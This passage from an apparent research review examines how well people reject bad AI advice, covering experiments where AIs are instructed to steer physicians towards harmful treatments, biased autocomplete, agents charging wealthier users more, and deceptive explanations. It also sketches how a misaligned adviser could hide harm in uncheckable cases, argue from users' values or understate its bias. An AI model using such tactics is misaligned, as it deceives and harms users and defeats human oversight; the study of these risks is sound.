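Another experiment tested people with the expertise to recognise harm. For *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026) recruited 225 physicians from 42 countries who worked in neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with severe neurological conditions. The physicians made a series of diagnostic and treatment decisions on anonymised real cases and could consult an AI.

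Each physician unknowingly used the same model under two conditions. In one, the model was instructed to steer the physician towards the correct option, and in the other, towards a harmful one. Experts had agreed on which options were correct and which were harmful. The study covered 2,485 decisions in which the model had an option to steer towards, or about 11 per physician.

| | AI steering towards correct options | AI steering towards harmful options |
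|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 83% | 25% |
| Harmful decisions | 2% | 49% |
| Neither | 15% | 26% |
| Physicians with at least one harmful decision | 21 of 225 | 190 of 225 |

Unlike the analysts, these doctors had strong reasons to refuse, since one option would injure the patient. They avoided that option about half the time, showing far more resistance than the analysts did. But only a quarter of decisions were correct, so doctors who avoided the harmful option often still chose a wrong one. Clinical experience did not clearly protect them.

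These results suggest that the doctors rejected roughly 17% of good advice and 51% of bad advice. In the worked example, where 10% of recommendations are harmful, these rates would give a gain of 0.26 per case, slightly less than the discriminating person's 0.32. The gain would vanish if the harmful share rose to about 14%. The estimate assumes that doctors who reject advice do no worse than they would have without it, which is doubtful because the conversation may already have drawn them away from the correct diagnosis. It also assumes that doctors would be equally alert to an adviser that was harmful only occasionally, but they might trust such an adviser more than one that kept pushing towards harm.

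Barrit and colleagues compared two versions of an AI, with no baseline of doctors working unassisted. Some of the fall in correct decisions reflects the loss of good advice. The 49% is harder to explain this way, since half of a group of specialists would be unlikely to choose a harmful option unprompted.

Of the 190 physicians who made harmful decisions with the adversarial AI, 141 reported nothing unusual about it, and only two physicians reported suspecting that it was systematically steering them. The others who noticed something may have attributed it to ordinary error. An override still works if a doctor mistakes sabotage for incompetence and rejects the advice, but a doctor who expects random mistakes has no reason to worry about the advice that sounds most convincing.

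### Judging an adviser by its reasons

If people seldom detect a hidden aim, they must be judging advisers by something else. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) distinguish two possible criteria: whether the adviser recommends what the person's values favour, and whether it gives reasons the person shares. An adviser can meet one without meeting the other. If someone puts family first, one adviser might recommend turning down a promotion because being present matters to the children. Another might recommend turning it down to keep the person free for a bigger job later. A third might recommend accepting it to provide for the children in the long run.

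The 121 participants, recruited online in the US and the UK, completed a questionnaire about their values. They then read eight everyday dilemmas with replies from three chatbots. One chatbot matched the participant's values in both its recommendation and its reasons, one only in its recommendation, and one only in its reasons. Participants chose which chatbot they would rather ask for advice.

Participants most often chose the chatbot whose reasons matched their own but which recommended the opposite decision (40% of choices). About 31% of choices went to the chatbot that matched them on both reasons and decision, and about 29% to the one that matched only on the decision. Participants mildly preferred an adviser whose recommendation went against what their values implied.

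Participants may have wanted to hear the case for the other decision from a chatbot that shared their reasons, which is a sensible use of advice. They were choosing whom to consult, not acting on a recommendation, and their favoured decision was inferred from questionnaire answers, not from what they said they would do. The preference also weakened when they imagined using the chatbots for new tasks. The chatbot that matched them on both reasons and decision gained 12.9 points relative to the one that matched only on reasons, and neither was consistently ahead. The share who wanted none of the three chatbots rose as the tasks gave the AI more control, from 12% when it would only be consulted to 38% when it would act for them.

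The advisers in this study had no hidden aim, but the way Park and colleagues built them shows how an adviser with one could work. For each dilemma, a language model wrote four replies, one for each combination of the two decisions and the two competing values. The researchers kept only replies for which independent readers could identify both the recommendation and the value behind it at least 85% of the time. They had selected the dilemmas for this purpose, and not every decision can be argued both ways from the same value. When a decision can be, an adviser that has already settled on a recommendation can look up what the person cares about and argue from that, so its appeal to the person's values is no evidence that it shares their aims. People who feel safe consulting a chatbot that they would never let act for them may underestimate how much it can do through advice.

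### Influence without a recommendation, and advice without influence

AI can influence people without recommending anything. In experiments with more than 2,500 people, researchers gave an autocomplete tool a preset bias and had participants write about issues such as the death penalty and fracking. Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* reports that the participants' own opinions moved towards the bias without their noticing. Warning them beforehand did not prevent this. Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, describes the same research, which appeared in *Science Advances*. Writers can refuse every suggested phrase, but a phrase does not look like advice, so it does not prompt them to consider whether to follow it. Overriding advice protects people when they make a decision, but in these experiments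 the tool had already changed the views they would use to decide.

In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026), participants made a donation decision with real financial consequences after talking to an AI chatbot, talking to another person, or receiving no advice. Participants found the AI advisers more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human ones, and also more sycophantic. The AI advisers gave more facts, stated their opinions more often and justified more of their recommendations. Yet donations did not differ between the three groups.

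One possible explanation is that people revise a hypothetical rating more easily than a donation of their own money. They may also have firmer views about charity than about fitness trackers. Or some advisers may have urged generosity and others caution, so that the shifts cancelled out and left the group averages equal. An experiment could test this by randomly assigning advisers to favor one or the other and comparing the people they advised.

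Cheung's experiment is therefore weak evidence against the other studies. Together with Sabour and colleagues' experiment, however, it shows that the common shortcut of judging an adviser's influence by how people rate it is unreliable. Cheung's participants trusted advisers that did not measurably change their donations, while Sabour and colleagues' participants changed their preferences under advisers they rated no better than the neutral one.

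### Leans that nobody planted

Researchers assigned all the hidden aims described so far, so these experiments don't show whether ordinary AI systems have any. When Herdagdelen and colleagues ran their agent without an assigned lean, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. Those defaults may be reasonable. But if analysts follow an agent's preferences as readily as they seemed to in the trial, many teams using the same model will reach the same conclusions and mistake their agreement for independent confirmation. The researchers warn of such false consensus, including in AI safety research.

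Some AI agents work against the user by default. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Mireshghallah (2026) ran 325,000 tests on 13 agents that chose flights, health insurance or graduate programmes for simulated users. The users' requests were identical, but the agents also had access to personal information such as emails. Eight of the 13 systematically picked more expensive options for wealthier users without being told to, and some still did so when told to find the cheapest option. The effect was largest in Claude Opus 4.8, the model that the 50 analysts worked with.

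Hiding the user's financial details largely removed the difference. Hiding other details did not, and in the insurance tests it sometimes made the difference up to 40% larger, because the agents inferred wealth from the remaining details. The tests show that the lean exists, but they involved no human participants, so they don't measure how often people would reject the recommendation. A traveller who asked for the cheapest flight could catch the problem by looking at the other fares, but someone choosing a graduate programme has no single number to check, and a more expensive programme may well be better.

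## Experiments with wrong or biased advice

Most experiments on bad AI advice test advice that contains errors rather than advice that serves a hidden aim. Experimenters edit a system's output, generate advice at random, or use a real system's own mistakes. They don't choose the errors to match what a particular reviewer is likely to miss.

These experiments measure how well people catch wrong advice, so they only partly substitute for tests of a misaligned adviser. They probably overstate how well the override would work against one, since an adviser with its own aims could confine its harmful recommendations to cases people cannot check. They also tend to include far more errors than a working system would produce, which should make the errors easier to notice. On the other hand, participants usually cannot order another test or ask a colleague, as they could at work.

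Few of the studies publish separate rejection rates for good and bad advice. In some cases simple arithmetic recovers them.

### A diagnostic aid that stopped working

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026), 48 participants classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI's help. They were 18 final-year medical students, 19 residents and 11 more experienced physicians. All had read that the AI was 96% accurate in validation. The AI was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the next ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the experimenters also paired each sound with the visual display of a different recording, as a further sign that the system was malfunctioning.

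The physicians' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Because there were only two possible answers and every recommendation in the last block was wrong, 58% accuracy means the physicians rejected 58% of the bad advice and accepted 42%.

In the first block, the AI was right nine times in ten and participants were 81% accurate, so they rejected between 10% and 21% of its correct recommendations, depending on how often they rejected the wrong one. If they rejected the wrong one 58% of the time, as in the last block, they rejected 16% of the correct ones. The rates of 58% and 16% are close to the 51% and 17% implied by the trial in which an AI steered doctors towards harm, but the tasks differ too much for the match to mean much.

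Schlicker and colleagues propose two tests of successful oversight. The person and the AI together should do better than the AI alone (the automation baseline), or at least no worse than the person alone (the unassisted baseline). The physicians did not beat both baselines in any block. In the first block, they did worse than the AI. In the other three, they did better than the AI but worse than physicians judging without it, even in the second block, where the AI was still right six times in ten. These results show that people can worsen the performance of a good system and that a bad system can worsen people's performance. Schlicker and colleagues compare both findings with *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone of earlier experiments on human-AI teams.

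Only six of the 48 physicians mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable. When asked directly whether the system had changed, 18 reported a decline. So most physicians who rejected wrong advice did so case by case, without concluding that the system had failed. Rejecting advice this way is enough to save some patients, but it gives nobody a reason to switch the system off.

### Judging before seeing the advice

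One remedy is to make people answer before they see the advice, so that it cannot shape their initial view. In the heart-sound trial, half of the physicians classified each recording and rated their confidence before they saw the AI's recommendation, and could then change their answer. The other half saw the recommendation before hearing the sound.

Schlicker and colleagues expected judging first to help, but it did not. In the last block, the judge-first group was right on 52% of recordings and the other group on 65%. The groups' results diverged across the four blocks by more than chance would readily explain (p = 0.037). The gap in the last block is less certain, because a simple test on the published averages, with 24 people in each group, gives a p-value of about 0.09. The trial is reasonable evidence that judging first did not protect these physicians, and weaker evidence that it harmed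 them.

The result is odd because the judge-first group had better evidence of the malfunction. Suppose a physician working alone is right 80% of the time. If the AI really were 96% accurate and its mistakes were unrelated to the physician's, the two would disagree on about two recordings in ten, and the AI would be right in 86% of those disagreements, so deferring would be sensible. If the AI is wrong every time, the same physician disagrees with it on eight recordings in ten. A physician who realized that the AI was always wrong could have scored 100% by doing the opposite of what it recommended.

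Many of the physicians seem to have doubted themselves instead. In the judge-first group, physicians' confidence in their initial, unaided answers fell during the experiment, although the accuracy of those answers stayed about the same. Their confidence also began to fall before their trust in the AI did. Schlicker and colleagues suggest, tentatively, that the advertised 96% led physicians to read each disagreement as their own mistake. Making an independent judgement first protects people only if they are still willing to trust that judgement after the AI disagrees.

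The trial's blocks always came in the same order, so fatigue could have contributed to the decline. The sound and display did not match in the last block, which makes it hard to say which cue mattered. It is also unusual for a system to fall from 90% to 0% within 40 cases, and a slower or patchier decline would presumably be harder to notice.

### Losing a judgement the person already had

The physicians did worse with a faulty AI than without one, so they must have abandoned correct judgements. A larger experiment at Ohio State University, reported in *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025), examined where this happens. It tested AI support for spotting hospital patients about to need emergency care. The participants were 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses, so the results mainly concern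 people still in training.

Each participant reviewed ten past intensive-care cases and rated how worried they were about the patient, from 0 to 10. Depending on the experimental condition, they had no AI support, a predicted chance of an emergency, highlights of the relevant data, or both the prediction and the highlights. Their score measured how well their ratings separated patients who needed emergency care from those who did not.

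In AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025), the researchers report that participants did 53% to 67% better with AI than without it when the AI's predictions were most accurate, but 96% to 120% worse when the predictions were most misleading.

A fall of more than 100% is possible on this scale. Suppose that without AI, participants rate emergency patients 7 and the others 3, a gap of 4 points. An improvement of 60% widens the gap to 6.4 points. A fall of 100% reduces it to zero, so the ratings no longer distinguish the two groups. A fall of 110% makes it −0.4, which means participants worry slightly more about the non-emergency patients.

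The algorithm did poorly on some cases that participants found easy when they worked alone. Seeing its advice changed their judgement, so they were not an independent check on it even in these cases, where overriding it should have been easiest. Participants who would have recognised an emergency unaided missed it when the screen showed a low percentage. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), the prediction appeared as a solid red bar, which far outweighed the effect of highlighted data that contradicted it.

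At the midpoint of each range, the AI would still help on average if misleading predictions made up less than about 36% of cases and all the others were of the best kind. Most real systems would meet that condition. But in such an average, many small gains on easy patients can outweigh one missed emergency, and a hospital might not accept that.

The study measures how far advice moved participants, which may be more useful for ratings than a rejection rate. It has no rejection rates because participants gave ratings and did not accept or reject anything.

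### What a 7% error rate counts

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, then do so again two weeks later with an AI's figures beside the images. The AI was a working cell detector, so its mistakes were real, not planted. It was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum share of tumour cells that direct DNA sequencing requires.

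The reported 7% rate of automation bias is the share of all AI-assisted assessments in which experts mistakenly moved from their own side of the 25% line to the AI's. It is not the share of correct judgements that wrong advice overturned. The experts made 560 assessments with the AI and switched sides in 67 of them. The switch was a mistake in 38 cases and an improvement in 29, and 38 is 7% of 560.

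In most of those 560 assessments, the expert could not have made this mistake, because either the AI was right or the expert had been wrong to begin with. The rate should be calculated only from cases in which the expert started out right and the AI was wrong. If, for example, the AI was wrong on a quarter of the images, and the experts had been right on 80% of those, there would have been 112 such cases, and the experts would have given way to the AI in 34% of them. If the AI was wrong on half of the images, the figure would be 17%.

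Rosbach and colleagues point out that 7% falls within the 6% to 11% that a 2012 review found in other branches of medicine. This match is informative only if the systems in those studies were wrong about equally often. With this method, a very accurate system will always produce a low figure, even if its users accept every mistake it makes. Rosbach and colleagues also quote an older pooled estimate that erroneous decision support raises the chance of an incorrect clinical judgement by 26%. That estimate avoids the problem because it compares cases with bad advice to cases without it.

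Some of the 38 reversals may have had nothing to do with the AI. An expert who estimates 24% one week might well estimate 27% two weeks later, and nobody judged the images twice without the AI, so the experiment couldn't measure how often this happens.

The study is more informative about how people use advice when the answer is a number. The experts' second estimates were close to a weighted average, with a weight of 0.55 on their own first estimate and 0.44 on the AI's. An expert who first thought 20% and then saw an AI figure of 40% would typically settle on about 29%. Averaging two independent estimates is sound practice, and the experts' average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when they had plenty of time and from 15.3 to 12.2 when they had ten seconds. But if the expert's 20% was right, 29% is on the wrong side of the 25% line, so giving a wrong number even partial weight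 can lead to the wrong decision.

With the ten-second limit, the weight on the AI's figure rose from 0.41 to 0.48. There were 19 harmful reversals both with and without the limit, but the estimates in those cases were off by an average of 28 percentage points with it and 19 without it.

### Giving way to a machine that guessed

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment on simulated drone strikes. Participants first saw a reminder that mistakes could kill children. They then saw eight images of possible targets in succession, each for about two thirds of a second and marked as enemy or civilian. One image reappeared without its mark, and participants had to say whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. A robot then gave its own view, and participants chose again before deciding whether to fire a missile.

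The robot described itself as fallible, but participants did not know that its views were random. It agreed with them half of the time, whether or not they were right. In the laboratory experiment, with 135 people, first choices were right 72% of the time. When the robot disagreed, participants switched to its view in 58% of cases, and accuracy dropped to 54%. In an online version with 423 people, they switched in 67% of cases, and accuracy dropped from 65% to 41%.

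The drop in accuracy from about 70% to about 50% therefore applies only to trials where the robot disagreed with the participant. When the robot agreed, almost nobody changed their answer, so accuracy stayed the same. Across all laboratory trials, final accuracy was about 63%, which is lower than the 72% participants achieved before hearing the robot but higher than the robot's own 50%.

The published laboratory figures are enough to separate the two rejection rates. Among the disagreements, let *a* be the share in which the participant was right and stood firm, and *b* the share in which the participant was wrong and switched. These are the two ways to end up right, so *a* + *b* = 53.8%. The switches consist of *b* plus the cases in which a participant who was right gave way, so (72.1% − *a*) + *b* = 58.3%. Solving the two equations gives *a* = 33.8% and *b* = 20.0%, and from these the following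 rates:

| First choice | Robot | Robot's advice | Share of trials | Advice rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Agrees | Good | 36% | 1% |
| Right | Disagrees | Bad | 36% | 47% |
| Wrong | Disagrees | Good | 14% | 28% |
| Wrong | Agrees | Bad | 14% | 1% |

Participants were more likely to resist the robot when it was wrong, so they had some ability to discriminate. Holbrook and colleagues found the same in their statistical model. (The online figures do not fit together in this way. They would imply that people gave way more often when they were right, which contradicts the model for that experiment, so one of the percentages must rest on a different count.)

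When the robot's agreement is also counted as advice, participants rejected 34% of all bad advice and 9% of all good advice. They were least likely to reject bad advice that confirmed a mistake. Studies that look only at disagreements leave out this kind of advice. When the robot agreed, participants who kept their answer became more confident by about 16 points out of 100, whether that answer was right or wrong.

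The participants may not have behaved foolishly. In the online experiment, they rated the robot's ability at the task 3.8 out of 5 and their own 2.9, and someone who believes that should usually defer. Their belief was mistaken, but little in the task could have corrected it, because they never learned who had been right. The random robot disagreed with them on six of the twelve trials, and few people would notice the difference from a robot that was right 90% of the time, which would have disagreed on about four.

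The task tested memory for flashed symbols, and the participants were students and members of the public with no military role, so the results are weak evidence about real targeting. They suggest, however, that reminding people of the stakes is not enough to make them resist the advice. The reminder may have had some effect, since participants were more reluctant to abandon a judgement of "civilian" than one of "enemy".

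### Errors in one direction

The robot's errors were as likely to spare a target as to condemn it. Real systems often err more in one direction, and people may not catch both kinds of error equally well. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested this with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one piece of student work already graded 5 out of 10 and a list marking its five answers correct or incorrect. For some teachers, four answers were correct, so the fair grade was 8 and the 5 was too harsh. For the others, one answer was correct, so the fair grade was 2 and the 5 was too lenient. The researchers told half the teachers that a colleague had given the grade and the other half that an AI had. The teachers then gave their own grade.

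The existing grade was always 3 points off. The table gives the average distance between the teachers' own grades and the fair one:

| Existing grade | Distance, colleague's label | Distance, AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 |

Teachers corrected a harsh grade less when they believed it came from an AI rather than a colleague. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the correction was 0.30 points (22%) smaller. In the raw averages, it was 0.20 points (14%) smaller. For lenient grades, the supposed source made no detectable difference.

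So the AI label made a difference only for harsh errors. Under either label, teachers still corrected harsh errors more fully than lenient ones, perhaps because they dislike lowering a student's grade.

More important than the label is that teachers corrected only part of the error, whoever had supposedly given the original grade. Their final grades were still 46% to 64% as far from the fair grade as the original had been, even though they had a list showing which answers were right, which made the error easy to see. Some of the remaining gap may be because teachers gave credit for effort or disagreed that four right answers out of five must mean an 8, but the conclusion held when the researchers moved the fair grade up or down by a point.

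Goulas and colleagues attribute the effect to the credibility of a strict AI. Teachers who considered the AI competent and responsible for its grades let harsh marks stand. The evidence for this explanation is rather unclear. In their analysis of causes, Goulas and colleagues treat the AI label as raising the grader's perceived ability in the harsh case, but in their descriptive results, teachers rated the AI as less able than the colleague in both cases. Teachers also gave these ratings after choosing their grades, and may have adjusted the ratings to fit.

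The study had no condition with a correct grade, so it cannot show how often teachers would have changed a good one. Its main contribution is to show that people's resistance to wrong advice depends on the direction of the error. A misaligned adviser that learned this could bias its advice in the direction people resist less.

### Advice biased against a group

Bias against a group is harder to catch than a wrong grade, because each recommendation can look reasonable and the bias shows only in the pattern across many. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, tested whether professionals would resist such bias even if they knew about it. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany.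 Each participant made twelve choices between two applicants for a job or a loan.

The applicants were real people whom the researchers had tested earlier. Job applicants had added numbers for five minutes, and loan applicants had decided how much of a sum to return to a lender. The professionals' pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had done. One group of professionals decided without AI. A second received recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat. The researchers warned the third group that relying on this AI could lead them to discriminate.

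The warning did not change how much people relied on the advice. In a conference abstract, Gaudeul and colleagues report that participants followed the AI in 55% of cases, whether or not it was biased. Participants therefore rejected each AI's advice about 45% of the time, like the indiscriminate person in the worked example.

It is also very little influence. People who ignored the AI and had unrelated preferences would have matched it half the time. On the scale used for the farming analysts experiment, where the agent's assigned preference had an effect of 0.72, the effect here would be about 0.10.

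Even so, the advice changed who got the jobs and loans. Without AI, the professionals favoured women over men with similar qualifications. With the fair AI, this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI it turned into a preference for men. The generic AI also made participants discriminate against Italian applicants. A small influence can have this effect if it consistently favours the same group, because rejecting advice at random weakens the bias but does not remove it.

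Participants tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality, and the fair AI did not remove this bias. The professionals' stated preferences affected their choices just as much with either AI as without one. People can use an override to act on their own prejudice as easily as to reject an AI's biased advice. This is presumably why EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's own summary of the research, concludes that human oversight may even perpetuate discrimination.

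Whether rejecting the AI's advice was needless depends on whose interests count. Most participants would have earned significantly more by following either AI every time, so for them nearly every rejection was a loss. But a woman whom the generic AI had marked down might get the job only if a participant rejected its advice. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, the professionals saw themselves as representing their employer and put its interests ahead of their own idea of fairness. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override. Such reviewers may be able to see the bias and still not consider correcting it part of their job.

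These professionals rejected far more advice than the participants in the other experiments, and Gaudeul and colleagues describe their behaviour as aversion to algorithms, the opposite of automation bias. One likely reason is that people who choose staff or borrowers for a living have firmer views about applicants than participants could form about a symbol they saw for two thirds of a second. Consistent with this, the uncertain participants in the drone experiment switched most.

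### Differences between reviewers

Individuals differed widely, and the usual signs of a good reviewer predicted these differences poorly. Experience made no difference to the results with heart sounds, but it did help the pathologists. Their reliance on the AI, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by about 0.06 with each step up through four bands of experience. Among the teachers, the AI label had its clearest effect on those under 51, those with postgraduate degrees and those most at ease with technology, though the differences between these groups and the rest were uncertain. This evidence does not support choosing the most tech-savvy staff to supervise an AI.

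An alternative is to measure people's ability at the task itself. CU Boulder Today's *Think a human reviewer can catch an AI mistake?* (2026) reports a study of face matching, in which software proposes that two photographs show the same person and a human reviews the match. David Dobolyi and colleagues gave nearly 4,000 people a standard test of face recognition and compared their judgements of similarity with those of six facial-recognition systems. Scores varied widely, and the people who scored highest judged similarity most like the systems did.

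The study measured agreement, not how often reviewers rejected false matches, but differences in ability of this kind matter a great deal for an override. If a system is right on 95% of pairs, a reviewer is right on 80%, and their mistakes are independent, they will disagree on 23% of pairs, and the reviewer will be right in only about one in six of those disagreements. Overriding the system every time they disagreed would mostly replace correct answers with wrong ones. A reviewer who is right on 99% of pairs would be right in about five out of six disagreements.

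If skilled reviewers judge faces much as the software does, they may be fooled by the same pairs. Dobolyi and colleagues also found that agreement between people and software sometimes differed between Black and white faces, and that the pattern varied from one system to another. A reviewer's overall score might therefore poorly predict how well they would catch a particular system's mistakes about a particular group. The EU rule requires two competent people to verify a biometric match but doesn't specify how to establish their competence.

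## Experiments on helping people reject bad advice

Choosing skilled reviewers can improve overrides, and so can changing what people see, what they earn or the order in which they work. Researchers have tested several such changes, which should be judged by their effect on the rejection rates for both bad and good advice. In the worked example, a change helps only if the increase in the rejection rate for bad advice is more than 0.9 times the increase for good advice.

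The remedies also differ in how much they rely on the adviser. Explanations and confidence figures usually come from the adviser itself, so they depend on its honesty. So does withholding advice that people would misuse. Incentives, outside checks, doing one's own research and making a judgment before seeing the advice can in principle work whatever the adviser's aims are, although in some of the experiments even these relied on the adviser.

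### Explanations

Explanations often just make AI advice more convincing, though they are meant to help people spot a faulty step and reject the conclusion. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations in ordinary language raised the share of correct advice that participants followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. The share of wrong advice that they overrode went from 40.0% to 37.7%, a change well within chance. In the worked example, these changes would add about 0.02 per case, entirely because people would follow more of the correct advice.

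*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) suggests why results vary so much between tasks. It reanalyses two earlier experiments and finds that explanations helped people identify fake hotel reviews, but hardly helped them judge whether a text was positive or negative. In the second task, the explanations contained little that people could not already see. If this pattern is general, explanations help most where people know least, which is also where a misaligned adviser can most easily mislead them.

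*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested several kinds of explanation on people who could follow the subject but mostly could not check the answer. The participants had finished high school and saw problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers from the language model DeepSeek R1. Each judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgement. About 25 people saw each kind of explanation. The last column below applies the participants' rejection rates to the worked example.

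| Shown with the AI's answer | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers rejected | Result per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% | 46% | 0.00 |
| An argument that the answer is right | 26% | 42% | +0.09 |
| A summary of the model's reasoning | 34% | 49% | +0.08 |
| The model's full reasoning | 25% | 46% | +0.14 |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 32% | 53% | +0.14 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided explanations and reasoning traces persuade people without informing them. That seems too harsh on the full reasoning, which led people to accept many more right answers and no more wrong ones. The conclusion fits the one-sided explanation better, since it raised acceptance of wrong answers from 54% to 58%. Participants most often called the one-sided explanation helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, although a different model, DeepSeek V3, had written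 it afterwards. They said this least often of the full reasoning, which the answering model had produced.

### Asking for the case on both sides

Arguments for and against were the only addition that clearly moved both rates in the right direction. However, the improvement on wrong answers was only about seven judgements in a hundred, and chance could easily produce a difference of that size between groups this small.

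*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) also tested the idea, in a pilot experiment with 192 participants. They answered difficult two-choice questions with a chatbot's help, and half also saw AI-written arguments for each choice. Those who saw the arguments were right 73% of the time and the others 69%, again a difference that could be due to chance. The chatbot alone was right 75% of the time, so neither group did better than they would have by simply accepting its answers.

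Researchers have tested this remedy only against ordinary errors, with mildly encouraging results. A misaligned adviser asked to argue against its own recommendation could choose weak objections and still appear balanced. In the exam experiment, one model gave the answer and another wrote the arguments, so the test was closer to an outside check than to asking one adviser for both sides. Competing advisers would have a stronger motive to find real flaws in each other's recommendations.

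### Explanations written to deceive

Danry et al. (2025) tested what happens when an AI's explanation supports a false conclusion. They had the language model GPT-3 complete "This is false because…" for true news headlines and "This is true because…" for false ones, and write honest explanations as well. The 589 participants rated how true each statement seemed from 1 to 5. They then saw an AI's verdict, with or without an explanation, and could revise their rating.

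A false verdict on its own raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation increased these shifts by another 0.32 and 0.72 points, or more than 40% each. Participants who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were not reliably better protected.

Deceptive explanations also moved ratings further than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. This may reflect the limits of the rating scale rather than lies being inherently more convincing, since someone who already rates a true headline 4 can move only one point towards the truth but three points away from it. Comparing explanations with bare verdicts avoids this problem because both push ratings in the same direction.

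This is the most direct evidence that a misaligned adviser could use explanations to serve its own aims. Such an adviser would start from a conclusion and then find reasons for it, as GPT-3 did here. Danry et al. kept only the best of the generated explanations, but a deceiver could do the same, and current models write far better arguments than GPT-3.

### Disclosing the adviser's bias

An explanation can warn people that an AI is biased, rather than justify its recommendation. Daish, Dix and colleagues tested such warnings on parole decisions in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026). Forty-eight non-experts decided whether to release convicted people, using profiles adapted from real American records. Each participant made 8 decisions alone, 16 with an AI's recommendation, and 32 with a recommendation and a chart. The chart indicated how biased the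 AI was and which ethnic group it treated unfairly.

The researchers balanced the simulated recommendations across sex, ethnicity and whether the person had gone on to reoffend, so the recommendations favoured no group and were right half the time. A random number generator produced the charts, so they contained no information about which recommendations were bad and could not have helped anyone reject those in particular. Accuracy was about 60% in all three conditions. Agreement with the AI was 59% without the charts and 57% with them, a difference that could be due to chance.

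Daish and colleagues nevertheless report that decisions became fairer. They measured the gap between each participant's accuracy on Black and white candidates, ignoring which was higher. The average gap shrank from one condition to the next, but an unbiased person's gap would also tend to shrink, because each condition included more decisions than the last, so the percentages varied less by chance. The last column below shows the average gap expected from an unbiased person who is right 60% of the time.

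| Condition | Decisions | Measured gap | Gap expected from chance alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 8 | 27 points | 27 points |
| AI recommendation | 16 | 17 points | 19 points |
| AI recommendation and chart | 32 | 11 points | 14 points |

Judging from the figures, the unequal numbers of decisions appear to account for the whole improvement, although Daish and colleagues had run a simulation beforehand and judged that this imbalance would not matter. The share of parole refusals that proved justified also rose, from 45% with no AI to 63% with the charts. But this is also an average of individual percentages, and someone who makes only eight decisions may refuse parole once or twice or not at all.

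The experiment therefore leaves open whether honest warnings about bias help people. It does illustrate a weakness of such warnings, because participants could not have told from the charts that the numbers were invented. A misaligned adviser could similarly understate its own bias, so the chart would be of little use unless an auditor produced it. Even then, the earlier experiment with recruiters and bankers suggests that a truthful warning may not change how people use the advice.

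### Stated confidence

Many systems show a confidence level with each recommendation. If a system is calibrated, its recommendations are right 70% of the time when it shows 70% confidence, and likewise at other levels. With such a system, people could accept the high-confidence recommendations and spend their effort on the rest.

People do not reliably reject bad AI advice, and they sometimes reject good advice. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), 373 participants saw an AI's judgments of whether statements were lies, which the AI made with varying confidence. Participants were reluctant to accept even highly confident accusations, partly because they overestimated their own ability to detect lies. Their involvement made the AI's results worse or had no effect.

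An AI's stated confidence can also change how confident people are in themselves. In *As Confidence Aligns* (2025), participants' self-confidence moved towards the AI's while they worked with it, and some of this effect remained when they later worked alone. Immediate feedback on their answers weakened the effect. People who take their self-confidence from the adviser lose some of the independence they need to judge its advice.

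Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, argue that calibration is not enough, because the AI's confidence also has to fit with the person's own. Suppose that someone is guessing whether a card is red, and the AI puts the chance at 70%. The figure could be right on average even if red comes up 80% of the time when the person leans towards black and 60% when the person leans towards red. People who sensibly combined the two opinions would then be most confident of red exactly when it was less likely. The two are well matched if red never becomes less likely as both the person and the AI grow more confident of it. (The paper calls this alignment, but it has nothing to do with the adviser's aims.)

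The experiment had 703 participants, 302 of whom only provided data for adjusting the AI. In each of 24 rounds, the other 401 saw 21 cards from a pile of 65, guessed the colour of a card drawn at random from the pile and stated their confidence. They then saw the AI's confidence and could change their guess. The AI was calibrated by design. The researchers varied how closely its confidence matched participants' own by skewing which cards they saw.

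Among people whose first guess was not the best one, those in the two well-matched groups ended on the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often than those in the poorly matched group. But in the poorly matched group, the researchers had slanted the visible cards towards the AI's figure. As a result, people and the AI disagreed less often, and the AI had fewer mistakes to correct. The difference may therefore be due as much to independent evidence as to a better confidence display.

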